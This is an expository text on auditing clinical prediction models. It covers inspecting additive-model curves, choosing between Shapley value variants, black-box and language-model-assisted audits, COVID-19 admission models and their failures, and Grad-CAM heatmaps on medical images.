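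An editor should therefore look at the related curves together, then compare the model's output for invented patients with and without the whole group of findings. This is a practical concern because Caruana's 2022 list of suspicious patterns in the pneumonia model includes an obstructed airway as well as asthma.

Changing the label is another option. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, a later study of 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) trained models to predict a wider set of bad outcomes. These included death, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. With that label, an asthmatic patient whom intensive care saved from respiratory failure no longer counts as a success, but a patient who was admitted to intensive care as a precaution and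 did well still counts as one.

### How clinicians fared with 85 curves

In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) tried this kind of inspection at a German university hospital. They trained an explainable boosting machine on 15,589 stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the developer then went through the model's 80 curves and 5 pair terms in four hours, about three minutes for each.

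The team found problems with 33 of the 85 curves and removed 18. Five of those concerned a blood-clotting test. A plot of the recorded values showed that the hospital had changed how it measured clotting in 2019, so what the model had learned from earlier patients no longer applied. Other curves contradicted medical knowledge. One gave patients within a narrow range of red blood cell levels a higher risk than patients on either side of it.

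The team also removed all five pair terms because nobody could work out what they meant for a patient, although they were the five most important terms by the model's own measure. Removing the 18 terms raised the AUROC from 0.646 to 0.680, but the 80 single-input curves had scored 0.681 without any editing, so the gain seems to have come from dropping the pair terms. *Pre-Deployment Audit of Actionability and Equity in Severe Tooth Loss Prediction* avoided this problem by leaving out pair terms from the start, so each change in a patient's answers corresponds to one known change in risk.

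The physicians commented, however, that most curves looked at least partly suspicious and that the team found it hard to decide which to remove. Team members tended to make up explanations for odd shapes without clear evidence. When they couldn't interpret a curve, they were more inclined to trust that the algorithm had found something real. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have removed different curves, but they did not test this.

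Models also become harder to inspect as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmission, with more than 4,000 terms. These were too many to discuss, so they showed the largest terms for individual patients. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top four were all counts of earlier hospital stays. This is a sensible way to check a single prediction, but an auditor who works like this will miss a bad curve that affects only patients nobody looked at.

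### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

Many models have no separate curves to read, because the effect of each input depends on many others. Shapley values divide one prediction of such a model among its inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the formula:

φᵢ = (1 / M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here φᵢ is the share credited to input i, and M is the number of inputs. R is one of the M! possible orders for revealing them, S_R is the set of inputs revealed before i in that order, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known.

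For example, a model might have two inputs, A and B, and an output in log-odds. Its expected output is −2.0 when neither input is known, −1.2 when only A is known, −1.4 when only B is known, and 0 when both are known.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | −1.2 − (−2.0) = 0.8 | 0 − (−1.2) = 1.2 |
| B first, then A | 0 − (−1.4) = 1.4 | −1.4 − (−2.0) = 0.6 |
| Average | 1.1 | 0.9 |

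The two shares add up to 2.0, the full difference between the baseline and the prediction. With 46 inputs, as in the pneumonia data, there are about 70 trillion possible sets of known inputs, so for most models software estimates the average from a sample.

To rank inputs by their overall influence, auditors usually average the size of each input's shares over many patients. These averages can hide an input that affects few patients, so an auditor looking for the asthma problem would do better to plot asthma's shares for asthmatic patients separately and check whether they are negative.

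### When one input copies another

The definition doesn't specify what it means for an input to be unknown, and when inputs are correlated, the choice of meaning can change the result completely. Suppose the model uses only A, but B always has the same value as A in the patient records. The baseline is −2 and this patient's prediction is 0.

Conditional Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs with values that usually go with the known ones. Knowing B is then enough to work out A, so the expected output reaches 0 as soon as either input is known, and whichever comes first gets all the credit. Interventional Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs with values from patients in general, regardless of the known ones, so knowing B doesn't change the expected output.

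| Version | Only A known | Only B known | Both known | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interventional | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

An auditor who wants to know the model's decision criteria needs the interventional version, because changing B would not change the output. The conditional version would wrongly flag B as a possible criterion and make A look half as important as it is. With nine copies of A in the data instead of one, each of the ten inputs would get a credit of only 0.2, and the auditor could miss a wrong criterion.

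Chen and colleagues show the same thing in real data. They trained a linear model on 25,535 participants in a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index, and the interventional version gave it no credit. The conditional version gave it some credit and reduced the credit of the other inputs.

The conditional version can still be useful to an auditor looking for stand-ins. If developers leave race out of a model but include postcode, the interventional version will give race no credit. The conditional version may give it substantial credit, because race and postcode are correlated. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) relates this to redlining, the practice of refusing services to certain neighbourhoods and so to the racial groups living there. Chen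 and colleagues point out that a plain correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.

The interventional version combines one patient's values with another's, so it can create impossible patients, such as one whose diastolic blood pressure is higher than the systolic. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how many of these combinations can lie far from anything in the training data. A model's output for such combinations is more or less arbitrary, but it still affects how much credit real patients' inputs get. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a version that keeps to realistic combinations.

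Researchers disagree about which version of Shapley values to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one group that recommends the interventional version for almost every purpose and another that prefers the conditional version for managing risk. It also mentions a catalogue of four different definitions, all called Shapley values. Readers of an audit report therefore need to know which definition was used, and the term "SHAP values" alone does not specify it.

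In *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue that SHAP is untrustworthy. They built an interpretable model of hospital readmission from about 1.2 million hospital stays, ran SHAP on it, and found that the inputs SHAP ranked highest did not match those with the largest coefficients. They attribute the mismatch to correlated inputs.

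This test shows less than they claim, because the two rankings measure different things. In a linear model, the interventional share of an input is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. A yes-or-no input with a coefficient of 1 that applies to 1% of patients gets an average share of about 0.02, while one with a coefficient of only 0.2 that applies to half of patients gets 0.10. The rankings would therefore differ even if SHAP made no errors. The heart-attack survey test by Bin Tareaf and colleagues is better evidence that SHAP makes errors, because it scored each method against the inputs' true importance. It found that the errors were moderate.

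An auditor cannot tell from a share, even an exact one, whether a criterion is acceptable. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, a guide for developers, recommends SHAP for turning predictions into clinical insights. Its example is a model of intensive-care patients with *E. coli* infections, in which sedative use was among the most influential inputs. Sedation is a treatment, often given because the patient is on a ventilator, so a high ranking for it is a reason to check whether the model depends on local treatment habits.

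### Auditing a model through its predictions alone

Hospitals often cannot see inside a commercial model, but they can usually enter patient data and get predictions back. The simplest way to audit a model with this access is partial dependence. The auditor takes a sample of patients, sets one input to the same value for all of them, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. Plotting the averages gives a curve for that input. For an additive model without pair terms, the plot recovers the model's own curve in log-odds, apart from a constant.

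Partial dependence also creates impossible patients when inputs are correlated. Because it averages over patients, it can hide opposite effects. If a drug raises the predicted risk for half of the patients and lowers it by the same amount for the rest, the curve will be flat.

Auditors can also fit a surrogate, a readable model trained to reproduce the original model's outputs. They often measure its faithfulness by R², the proportion of the variation in those outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A surrogate can have a high R² and still miss a serious fault in the original. For example, if the original model's log-odds have a variance of 2 and are too low by 1 for 6% of patients, a surrogate that reproduced everything except this error would have an R² of 0.97.

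Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether a language model could do this work. They used the records of 19,435 stroke patients from an international trial in the 1990s. On the patients who had joined the trial earlier, they trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, for each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They then made three copies of each of the eight models and planted one flaw in each copy:

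- In eight copies, the model underestimated the risk of a subgroup, such as women who had lost half of their field of vision.
- In eight, a known risk factor worked backwards, so that drowsiness, for example, lowered the predicted risk.
- In eight, the risk jumped or dropped at an arbitrary point, such as a sudden fall above the age of 78.

The subgroup errors and the jumps were each one point in log-odds. An error of that size would lower a 21.5% risk of death, the average among the later patients, to 9.2%.

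OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. Its only tool let it run calculations and get a model's predictions for any patients it made up. For each model, it had to produce a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships, all in a form a program could check. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were of the same flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors. Because the three audits of each model always agreed, the result amounts to 23 successes in 24 independent tests. Its surrogates were also more faithful than one designed by a human analyst, with an average R² of 0.976 against 0.959. But they typically had 128 terms, compared with the analyst's 42, and few doctors would read a description that long.

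A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24. The script had an advantage in this comparison, because they knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. Still, anyone who knows which flaws to look for may not need a language model to find them.

### False alarms and unannounced flaws

The language model also reported many problems besides these. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. For most reports, the test required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. They had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, typically a step of 0.15 in a model built from decision trees, whose curves always consist of steps. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

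The language model listed an average of 17 problems for models without planted flaws and 10 for models with them, so a longer list did not indicate a flawed model. The order of the list was more useful, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful audits. But the lists for clean models also had a first item, and in 11 of those 24 audits it was a problem that the program could not find. Liu and Yang suggest using the language model to propose problems and a program to check each of them on the audited model before a person reads the list. These checks require more queries but no patient outcomes.

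A separate test used the unexpected relationships to check whether patterns in a model are also true of patients. The language model listed 601 of these relationships in the eight clean models. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. After Liu and Yang dropped every relationship that failed a check on the training data, a third of the rest held in later patients, about the same proportion as for relationships from an ordinary statistical scan. A model contains a good deal of noise from its training data, and an accurate description of the model includes that noise.

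The success with planted flaws may not carry over to real audits. The flaws were large, and the one the language model missed was among the smallest. The instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the study doesn't show what the language model would find without those hints. The study covers a single, much-studied dataset, and the language model may have known the published results on it.

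Many wrong criteria found in practice would not fit any of the three categories. The asthma pattern would, because the model treats a risk factor as protective. But a sepsis model's reliance on antibiotic orders involves no reversed effect or odd jump, so an auditor has to know when the alarm is supposed to go off to object to it.

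## COVID-19 hospitalisation triage: what audits of admission models found

When hospitals are short of beds in an epidemic, doctors must choose which infected patients to admit, which to send home, and which to send home with extra monitoring. A patient sent home too early may deteriorate and die, but admitting someone who would have recovered at home takes a bed from somebody else. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built many models to help with this choice.

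A bed manager could use such a model to estimate how many of today's patients will be admitted to a ward, while a doctor could use it to judge which of them need to be admitted.

### Five models trained on the same patients

*On the explainability of hospitalization prediction on a large COVID-19 patient dataset* (Girardi, Vagenas and colleagues, 2021) compared the criteria of several admission models, using the records of 110,996 US patients who had tested positive between March 2020 and February 2021. Most of the patients were in Ohio or Louisiana, and 13,914 (13%) were admitted to hospital within four weeks of diagnosis.

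The team left out race, insurance and location to reduce bias. It kept age, sex, symptoms, chronic illnesses, other diagnoses, vital signs and laboratory results, and dropped anything recorded after admission. Vital signs and laboratory results had a separate input for each of 17 time intervals, which brought the total to 1,573 inputs per patient.

The five types of model were a random forest, a similar method called extra trees, a neural network, a neural network joined to a second one that read the measurements as a time series, and a network designed by automatic software. The team trained each type in three scenarios:

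- In the first, the models had all the inputs.
- In the second, they had roughly what a general practitioner would know. The team removed acute diagnoses such as pneumonia, sepsis and low blood oxygen, along with two specialised blood tests.
- In the third, the team removed everything recorded in the last day before admission, to see how well the models could predict further ahead.

The table gives each model's F1 score for the hospitalised patients. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged patients who were hospitalised, with recall (sensitivity). A perfect model scores 1, and a model that flagged every patient in this group would score 0.22.

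| Model | All inputs | General practitioner | One day earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Extra trees | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Neural network with time series | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Automatically designed network | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The scores are close. With all inputs, the random forest had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.82, while the neural network had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.85. The network therefore identified slightly more of the hospitalised patients but produced more false alarms.

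All these scores come from randomly held-out patients in the same database. Girardi and colleagues said they did not have time to test the models on outside data or in clinical use.

### Similar scores, different reasons

The team then calculated Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs, and listed the 35 most influential inputs for the random forest and for the neural network. Only 12 inputs were on both lists. Laboratory values and vital signs made up 60% of the forest's list and 6% of the network's. In the general practitioner scenario, they made up 71% of the forest's list and 6% of the network's.

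The two models differed in their use of laboratory values and vital signs, which made up 21 of the forest's 35 inputs but only 2 of the network's. At least 10 of the 12 shared inputs must therefore have been of other kinds, such as age or a diagnosis. The forest's list had only 14 inputs of those kinds, so the two models largely agreed about them. The third scenario fits this reading, since removing the last day before admission took away most of the laboratory values and the overlap rose from 12 inputs to 25.

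The lists can differ without any of them being wrong, because the same illness leaves several traces in a record. A patient who is short of oxygen may have a low reading from a finger clip, a fast breathing rate and a written diagnosis of hypoxia. A model can predict well from any of these, so an input can be influential in one model without being necessary for an accurate prediction. Girardi and colleagues suggest that the data contained more good predictors than the models needed. This would also explain why removing pneumonia and low oxygen, both obvious reasons to admit someone, lowered the models' F1 scores by only 0.02 to 0.05.

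Errors in the Shapley values could also have contributed. Girardi and colleagues checked that different ways of approximating these values gave similar results for the neural networks, which makes a gross calculation error less likely. But they also recommend SHAP as a method that can handle correlated inputs, which is too generous because different versions of Shapley values treat such inputs very differently.

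An audit applies only to the model that was audited. If a hospital audits the random forest but installs the neural network because the two score about the same, it has not checked the model it is using. The two could also fail under different conditions. A shortage of blood tests would probably worsen the forest's predictions more, while a change in how doctors record diagnoses would probably worsen the network's more. Neither model's list of most important inputs shows which facts matter most medically, since another model trained on the same patients produced a different list.

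Girardi and colleagues conclude that such dependencies need careful evaluation before anyone uses the models for high-stakes decisions. They did not test suspect inputs by changing them one at a time. An auditor could, for example, lower an invented patient's oxygen reading without adding a diagnosis of hypoxia, then add the diagnosis without lowering the reading, and compare how each model responds.

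### Tests that nobody ordered

As with the kidney test in the pneumonia data, the fact that a doctor ordered a test may itself predict the outcome. Girardi and colleagues do not examine this possibility, but they report how many values were on record for each group. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Measurement | Recorded, not hospitalised | Recorded, hospitalised | Median, not hospitalised | Median, hospitalised |
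|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin (g/dL) | 12,417 (13%) | 11,053 (79%) | 13.2 | 12.9 |
| Creatinine, a kidney test (mg/dL) | 12,369 (13%) | 10,898 (78%) | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation (mg/dL) | 3,075 (3%) | 4,894 (35%) | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| D-dimer, a clotting test (ng/mL) | 2,120 (2%) | 3,296 (24%) | 727 | 870 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 49,366 (51%) | 14,469 (104%) | 85 | 84 |

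The percentages are approximate. The hospitalised group had more recorded heart rates than patients, and the same is true of blood pressure, so some counts must include repeated measurements or patients whom the team later excluded.

Even so, hospitalised patients were about six times as likely to have a haemoglobin result, although the typical value was almost the same in both groups. If the counts are taken at face value, a rule that flags everyone with a haemoglobin result would have a precision of 0.47, a recall of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.59. That F1 is well below the trained models' 0.79 to 0.83, but high for a rule that ignores the test's value.

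The models had no input marking a test as not done, because the team filled each gap with the median of the training patients. The gaps may still have been detectable. If nearly four in five patients have exactly the same haemoglobin value, a decision tree can separate them from the rest with two cuts, one just below that value and one just above. This would be harder for a neural network, which responds more smoothly to its inputs. The difference might be one reason why laboratory values dominated the forest's list and hardly appeared on the network's, though nobody has tested this on these models.

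An auditor could enter an invented patient whose test result is the median used to fill in missing values, then change that result to a slightly different normal value. The two patients are medically identical, so a jump in the predicted risk would show that the model was detecting whether a doctor had ordered the test. The auditor could also train a model only on which tests were recorded, without their results, and compare its performance with that of the full models.

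The time intervals might also have revealed which patients were hospitalised. Inputs for hospitalised patients stopped at admission, which came within four days of diagnosis for 79% of them, while inputs for everyone else apparently continued for up to 28 days. Blood tests dated two weeks after diagnosis would then come mostly from patients who had stayed out of hospital. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone has no results from the following weeks, so a model that used this pattern would do worse in practice than in testing.

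### What "hospitalised" records

Girardi and colleagues labelled patients as hospitalised if they had a stay of more than 24 hours, including in an emergency department. This label depends on doctors' decisions and hospital capacity, so it can differ from what the patient needed. It would include a patient who spent a day and a half in an emergency department waiting for a bed, but not one who was sent home because the hospital was full or who was admitted to a hospital outside the database. Girardi and colleagues mention admissions outside the database and suggest that sudden bed shortages might have caused them.

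A model trained on this label learns past admission practice, which is what a bed manager needs as long as the practice doesn't change. But a doctor who relies on the model to decide whom to admit is following what other doctors would probably have done, including any mistakes they tended to make.

Cavallaro, Moiz and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting factors associated with COVID-19-related ICU admission and death outcomes*, show that the patients clinicians admit to intensive care can differ greatly from the patients who die. Of the 13,954 patients they studied in English hospitals during the first wave of the pandemic, 5,758 went into intensive care and 5,007 died. More than half of those who died (2,732) had never been in intensive care.

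The team trained models to predict each of the two outcomes from the same inputs: age, sex, ethnicity, chronic conditions, pregnancy, date of admission and whether the patient had been tested without having symptoms. The table gives odds ratios from a logistic regression. With the other factors held fixed, an odds ratio above 1 means the factor is associated with higher odds of the outcome, and one below 1 means lower odds.

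| Factor | Odds ratio for intensive care | Odds ratio for death |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra 10 years of age | 0.76 | 1.56 |
| Obesity | 3.37 | 1.16 |
| Chronic respiratory disease | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| Chronic neurological condition | 0.32 | 1.06 |
| Asthma | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| Male sex | 1.74 | 1.54 |
| Ethnicity not recorded | 0.16 | 0.97 |

The odds ratios for death are not statistically significant for obesity, neurological conditions, asthma or unrecorded ethnicity, but the contrast for age is clear. Compared with an otherwise similar patient of 50, a patient of 80 had nearly four times the odds of dying but less than half the odds of going into intensive care. A triage model trained to predict intensive-care admission would therefore give the older patient a lower score.

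It is hard to judge whether this makes age a wrong criterion. Cavallaro and colleagues suggest that doctors may have judged that older patients had less to gain from intensive care, where treatments such as mechanical ventilation are exhausting. That can be a valid reason. But in a second model, built from many small decision trees, Shapley values showed that the effect of age on intensive-care admission dropped abruptly at 60. Patients' bodies do not change suddenly at that age, and Cavallaro and colleagues think some doctors may have been applying an age limit. A model trained on these decisions would continue to apply any such limit without anyone having approved it.

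The figures for obesity have at least two possible explanations. Doctors may have admitted obese patients to intensive care more readily than necessary, or intensive care may have worked so well for these patients that few of them died. The second explanation would be the same problem as with asthma in the pneumonia data. The asthma figures here have the same pattern, with more intensive care and slightly fewer deaths, although the difference in deaths could be due to chance.

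Unrecorded ethnicity was among the strongest predictors that a patient would not be admitted to intensive care, though it is very unlikely to have influenced the doctors. Cavallaro and colleagues suspect that staff were more likely to record a patient's ethnicity once the patient had reached intensive care. If so, the input was partly a result of the outcome it was used to predict, and it would be useless when doctors are deciding whether to admit someone.

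Both of the team's models predicted intensive-care admission better than death. The tree-based model had an AUROC of 0.83 for intensive care and 0.68 for death, though adding laboratory results to the inputs might have narrowed this gap. Because doctors decide who is admitted to intensive care, a developer who chose the label with the higher score would have ended up with a model that predicts doctors' decisions rather than patients' outcomes.

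A doctor who is short of beds needs to know how much difference a bed would make to each patient. Using death as the label does not measure this either, because some patients will die wherever they are treated and others survive only because they were admitted.

### A readable rule that did not work at admission

Even a model with sensible criteria and a definite outcome can fail as a triage tool. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, used blood samples from 485 patients in the Wuhan region of China to build a short decision tree that predicts death. It uses three measurements:

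- lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells;
- C-reactive protein;
- lymphocytes, white blood cells that often fall in severe COVID-19.

A doctor can read the rule in a few seconds, and all three measurements are plausible signs of severe illness. Yan and colleagues reported that the rule predicted deaths more than 10 days ahead with over 90% accuracy. Asian Scientist's *These Three Biomarkers May Predict COVID-19 Death Risk* quotes them recommending the rule for quickly prioritising patients in crowded hospitals.

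Other hospitals soon tested the rule. Quanjel, van Holten and colleagues did so in the Netherlands, in *Replication of a mortality prediction model in Dutch patients with COVID-19*. Dupuis, De Montmollin and colleagues (2021) tested it in intensive care in France and reported "limited applicability" in their title, as cited in *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19*. *Machine learning-based derivation and external validation of a tool to predict death* (Xu, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the accuracy of a rule based on three blood markers, apparently the same rule, fell from 90% to between 40% and 50% in an outside group of patients.

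A test in Chicago helps to explain the failure. For *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (2021), Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues looked for published models they could apply to 207 patients at their own hospital, using the first results from within 24 hours of admission. Only 8 of the 41 papers they reviewed described a model in enough detail to apply and used information the hospital had. The Wuhan rule had an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.79). The team could apply it to only 145 patients (70%) because the others lacked at least one of the three blood tests.

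The rule's first step predicts death for anyone whose LDH is above 365 units per litre. The average LDH was 274 in the Wuhan patients but 386 in Chicago. At least a quarter of the Chicago patients with an LDH result were above 417, so the first step alone would have predicted death for more than a quarter of them, yet only about 10% of the patients in the test died. The rule also performed poorly at a London hospital with a similar average LDH.

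The timing of the blood samples was another problem. Yan and colleagues had tested the rule on the latest complete sample from each of 110 patients, 13 of whom died. They also applied it to earlier samples to get the 10-day figure. But a patient's latest sample may have been taken shortly before death or discharge, when the outcome is much easier to predict, while a doctor deciding on admission has only the first sample.

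The three measurements can also change sharply from one day to the next, as Masvekar, Kosa and colleagues (2022) found in *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality*, which followed 20 critically ill patients in Italy. The values were often abnormal in patients who survived. With a fixed threshold, the prediction for the same patient could change from death to survival within a day.

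The choice of measurements only partly explains the Wuhan rule's poor performance. The best published model in the Chicago test, with an AUROC of 0.89, also used LDH and C-reactive protein, but it combined them with age in a logistic regression instead of applying fixed cut-offs one after another. Only 21 of the 207 patients died, so the figures for both models are rough, but the two confidence intervals do not overlap. Galanter and colleagues note that the models without age did poorly, and the Wuhan rule was one of them. A doctor could have seen from the rule that age was missing, but not that the LDH threshold was too low for Chicago.

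A local model was not clearly better. The Chicago team trained its own mortality model on the hospital's first 309 patients, and its AUROC fell from 0.98 on those patients to 0.84 on the next 207. Doctors' habits had changed in the meantime. For example, the share of patients without an LDH result rose from 16.5% to 27.5%.

### Whether transparency was what these models lacked

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods in Combating Pandemics*, Giuste, Shi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 151 papers on explainable AI and COVID-19. They observe that few of the many AI models built during the pandemic had much effect on patient care, which they attribute largely to a lack of transparency. The Wuhan rule is a counterexample, because it failed despite being about as transparent as a model can be. Its failure had more to do with when the blood was taken and who the patients were.

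Adding explanations to a model doesn't make it useful either. In *Machine learning-based prediction models for home discharge in patients with COVID-19*, Zapata, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained six models to predict which of 1,578 patients in Florida would go home from hospital and which would need another kind of care. The models were right for 84% or 85% of patients, but 85% of patients went home, so always predicting "home" would have done as well. Three of the six apparently did that, since they identified none of the patients who needed other care. The best model identified 10% of them.

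Zapata and colleagues nevertheless calculated Shapley values and listed age, body weight and heart rate as the top inputs. The list looks sensible, so a reader who saw only the list and the accuracy figure could easily think the models worked. An auditor should check that a model separates the patients at all before asking how it does so.

A model can also rank patients well and still miss most of those at risk. Xu and colleagues built their own mortality model from information available in the first 24 hours in hospital. On patients from Wuhan it had an AUROC of 0.85, but at a threshold of 50% it flagged only 22% of those who later died. To identify more of them, a hospital would have to choose a much lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

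### Emergency-admission models in 2026

Researchers now build similar models for emergency departments in general, and some newer studies address the problems found in the pandemic models. One suspicion is that admission depends on which doctor a patient sees. Brown, Marostica and Martini (2026), in *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?*, tested this at a Mayo Clinic hospital in Arizona. They trained ten types of model on 186,094 visits from 2020 to 2023, with and without the identity of the doctor or other clinician assigned to the patient, and tested them on 58,151 visits from 2024.

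Clinicians with at least 1,000 visits admitted between 24.3% and 39.9% of their patients. But adding the clinician's identity raised the best model's AUROC only from 0.8906 to 0.8911, and none of the ten models' AUROCs changed by more than 0.003. Brown and colleagues conclude that admission rates differed mostly because the clinicians saw different patients.

This is only partly reassuring about one possible wrong criterion. As Brown and colleagues acknowledge, a clinician's habits may matter mainly for borderline patients, and an effect on so few people would hardly change the AUROC. Testing a single hospital also can't reveal habits that all its clinicians share. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier study of US emergency departments that admitted between 14% and 72% of their patients, depending on the hospital. A model trained on data from the hospital at either extreme would learn that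 hospital's admission threshold as if it were a medical fact.

Some developers now deliberately use missing tests as model inputs. Dave, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage*, trained models on 526,145 visits to two Montreal hospitals, and the best had an AUROC of 0.86. One of its inputs is the number of vital signs the triage nurse did not measure. Dave and colleagues reason that a missing measurement can reflect a clinical judgement, because nurses routinely skip the test of consciousness for patients who are plainly alert. The inputs also include the hour of arrival and how many other patients arrived in the previous hour.

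These inputs suit the model's stated purpose of helping the hospital prepare beds early, but they would be poor reasons for deciding whether a particular patient should have one. Because the model has a named input for missing tests, an auditor can at least see it and test its effect.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, used a different label. Their models predict whether a patient at a Chinese hospital will have a critical event, such as intensive care admission, ventilation or death, within 72 hours of triage. The models use only what staff had recorded by the end of triage, and the team excluded patients who had already had such an event. These choices avoid the timing problem of the Wuhan rule.

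The label still depends partly on clinicians' judgment, because they decide who goes into intensive care. So does one of the inputs, the urgency level that the triage nurse assigns. Wu and colleagues therefore ran further analyses with a narrower label and refitted the model without the urgency level. Their main tree-based model had an AUROC of 0.828 on held-out patients. At the chosen threshold, it identified 66% of the critical events, and 29% of the patients it flagged went on to have one. In repeated tests on the development data, logistic regression did almost as well as the tree-based models, with an average AUROC of 0.821 against 0.831 and 0.833. A hospital would therefore lose very little performance by choosing logistic regression, whose weights its doctors can read.

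The choice of patients remains a weakness. Of 61,384 adult visits with a completed electronic triage record, only 2,518 led to observation or hospital care, and Wu and colleagues drew their 1,842 patients from those visits. The model wasn't trained on patients whom staff sent home, so it can't show whether any of them should have stayed.

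## Heatmaps on medical images and how far they can be trusted

An image consists only of pixel brightness values, with no named inputs for an auditor to ask about as there are in a patient record. Auditors of image networks therefore often start with heatmaps, which mark the regions that seem to have influenced an output.

### How software makes a heatmap

The simplest heatmap is a map of gradients:

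E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image and S is the network's score for one diagnosis. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Software calculates the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass through the network, then colours the pixels with the largest gradients.

These maps tend to be noisy. They can also miss important evidence, because when a network is already certain, a small change in any pixel may hardly affect its score. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps for several copies of the image, each with random speckle added. Integrated Gradients deals with the missed evidence by adding up the gradients as the image goes from blank to full strength.

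Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method that works on regions instead of single pixels. They designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of learned pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a stack of feature maps, each of which is a coarse grid recording how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM turns this stack into a heatmap for a diagnosis c in four steps:

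1. Calculate the gradient of the diagnosis score yᶜ with respect to every cell of every feature map Aᵏ.
2. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each map. The average is that map's weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, and set negative values to zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
4. Stretch the result to the size of the image and lay it on top in colour.

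In an invented example, a pneumonia network has three feature maps of four cells each.

| Feature map | Weight | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed letter | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazy tissue | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Clear lung | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Heatmap | | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The heatmap is brightest at the top left, where the letter is. It doesn't show the clear lung at the top right, which was evidence against pneumonia, because step 3 removed the negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues drop these values because they probably belong to other classes.

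Grad-CAM maps are coarse. DenseNet-121, a network that researchers often use for chest X-rays, produces a 10 by 10 grid from an image 320 pixels wide, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A chest drain and the edge of a collapsed lung could easily fall in the same cell.

### Where, but not what or why

An auditor sees only the last row of the table. The feature maps of a real network are not labeled, so a heatmap shows where the evidence was but not what it was.

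Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It was right for only 82% of the pictures in a later test. Grad-CAM maps were brightest on faces and hairstyles. The network had also mistaken several female doctors for nurses, and a count of the training pictures showed that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%. The heatmaps drew attention to faces and hair, but the team had to infer the role of gender from the mistakes and the count.

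A bright patch on a heatmap at the base of a lung could mean that the network responded to fluid, a drain, or the shadow of a breast. The heatmap also doesn't show whether that feature is a valid reason for the diagnosis. A drain lies inside the chest, where a radiologist would expect the evidence to be, so a heatmap that highlights it can look plausible even if the drain is not a valid reason. Some features, such as the graininess typical of one scanner, affect the whole image and have no single location to mark.

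### Do heatmaps depend on the network?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

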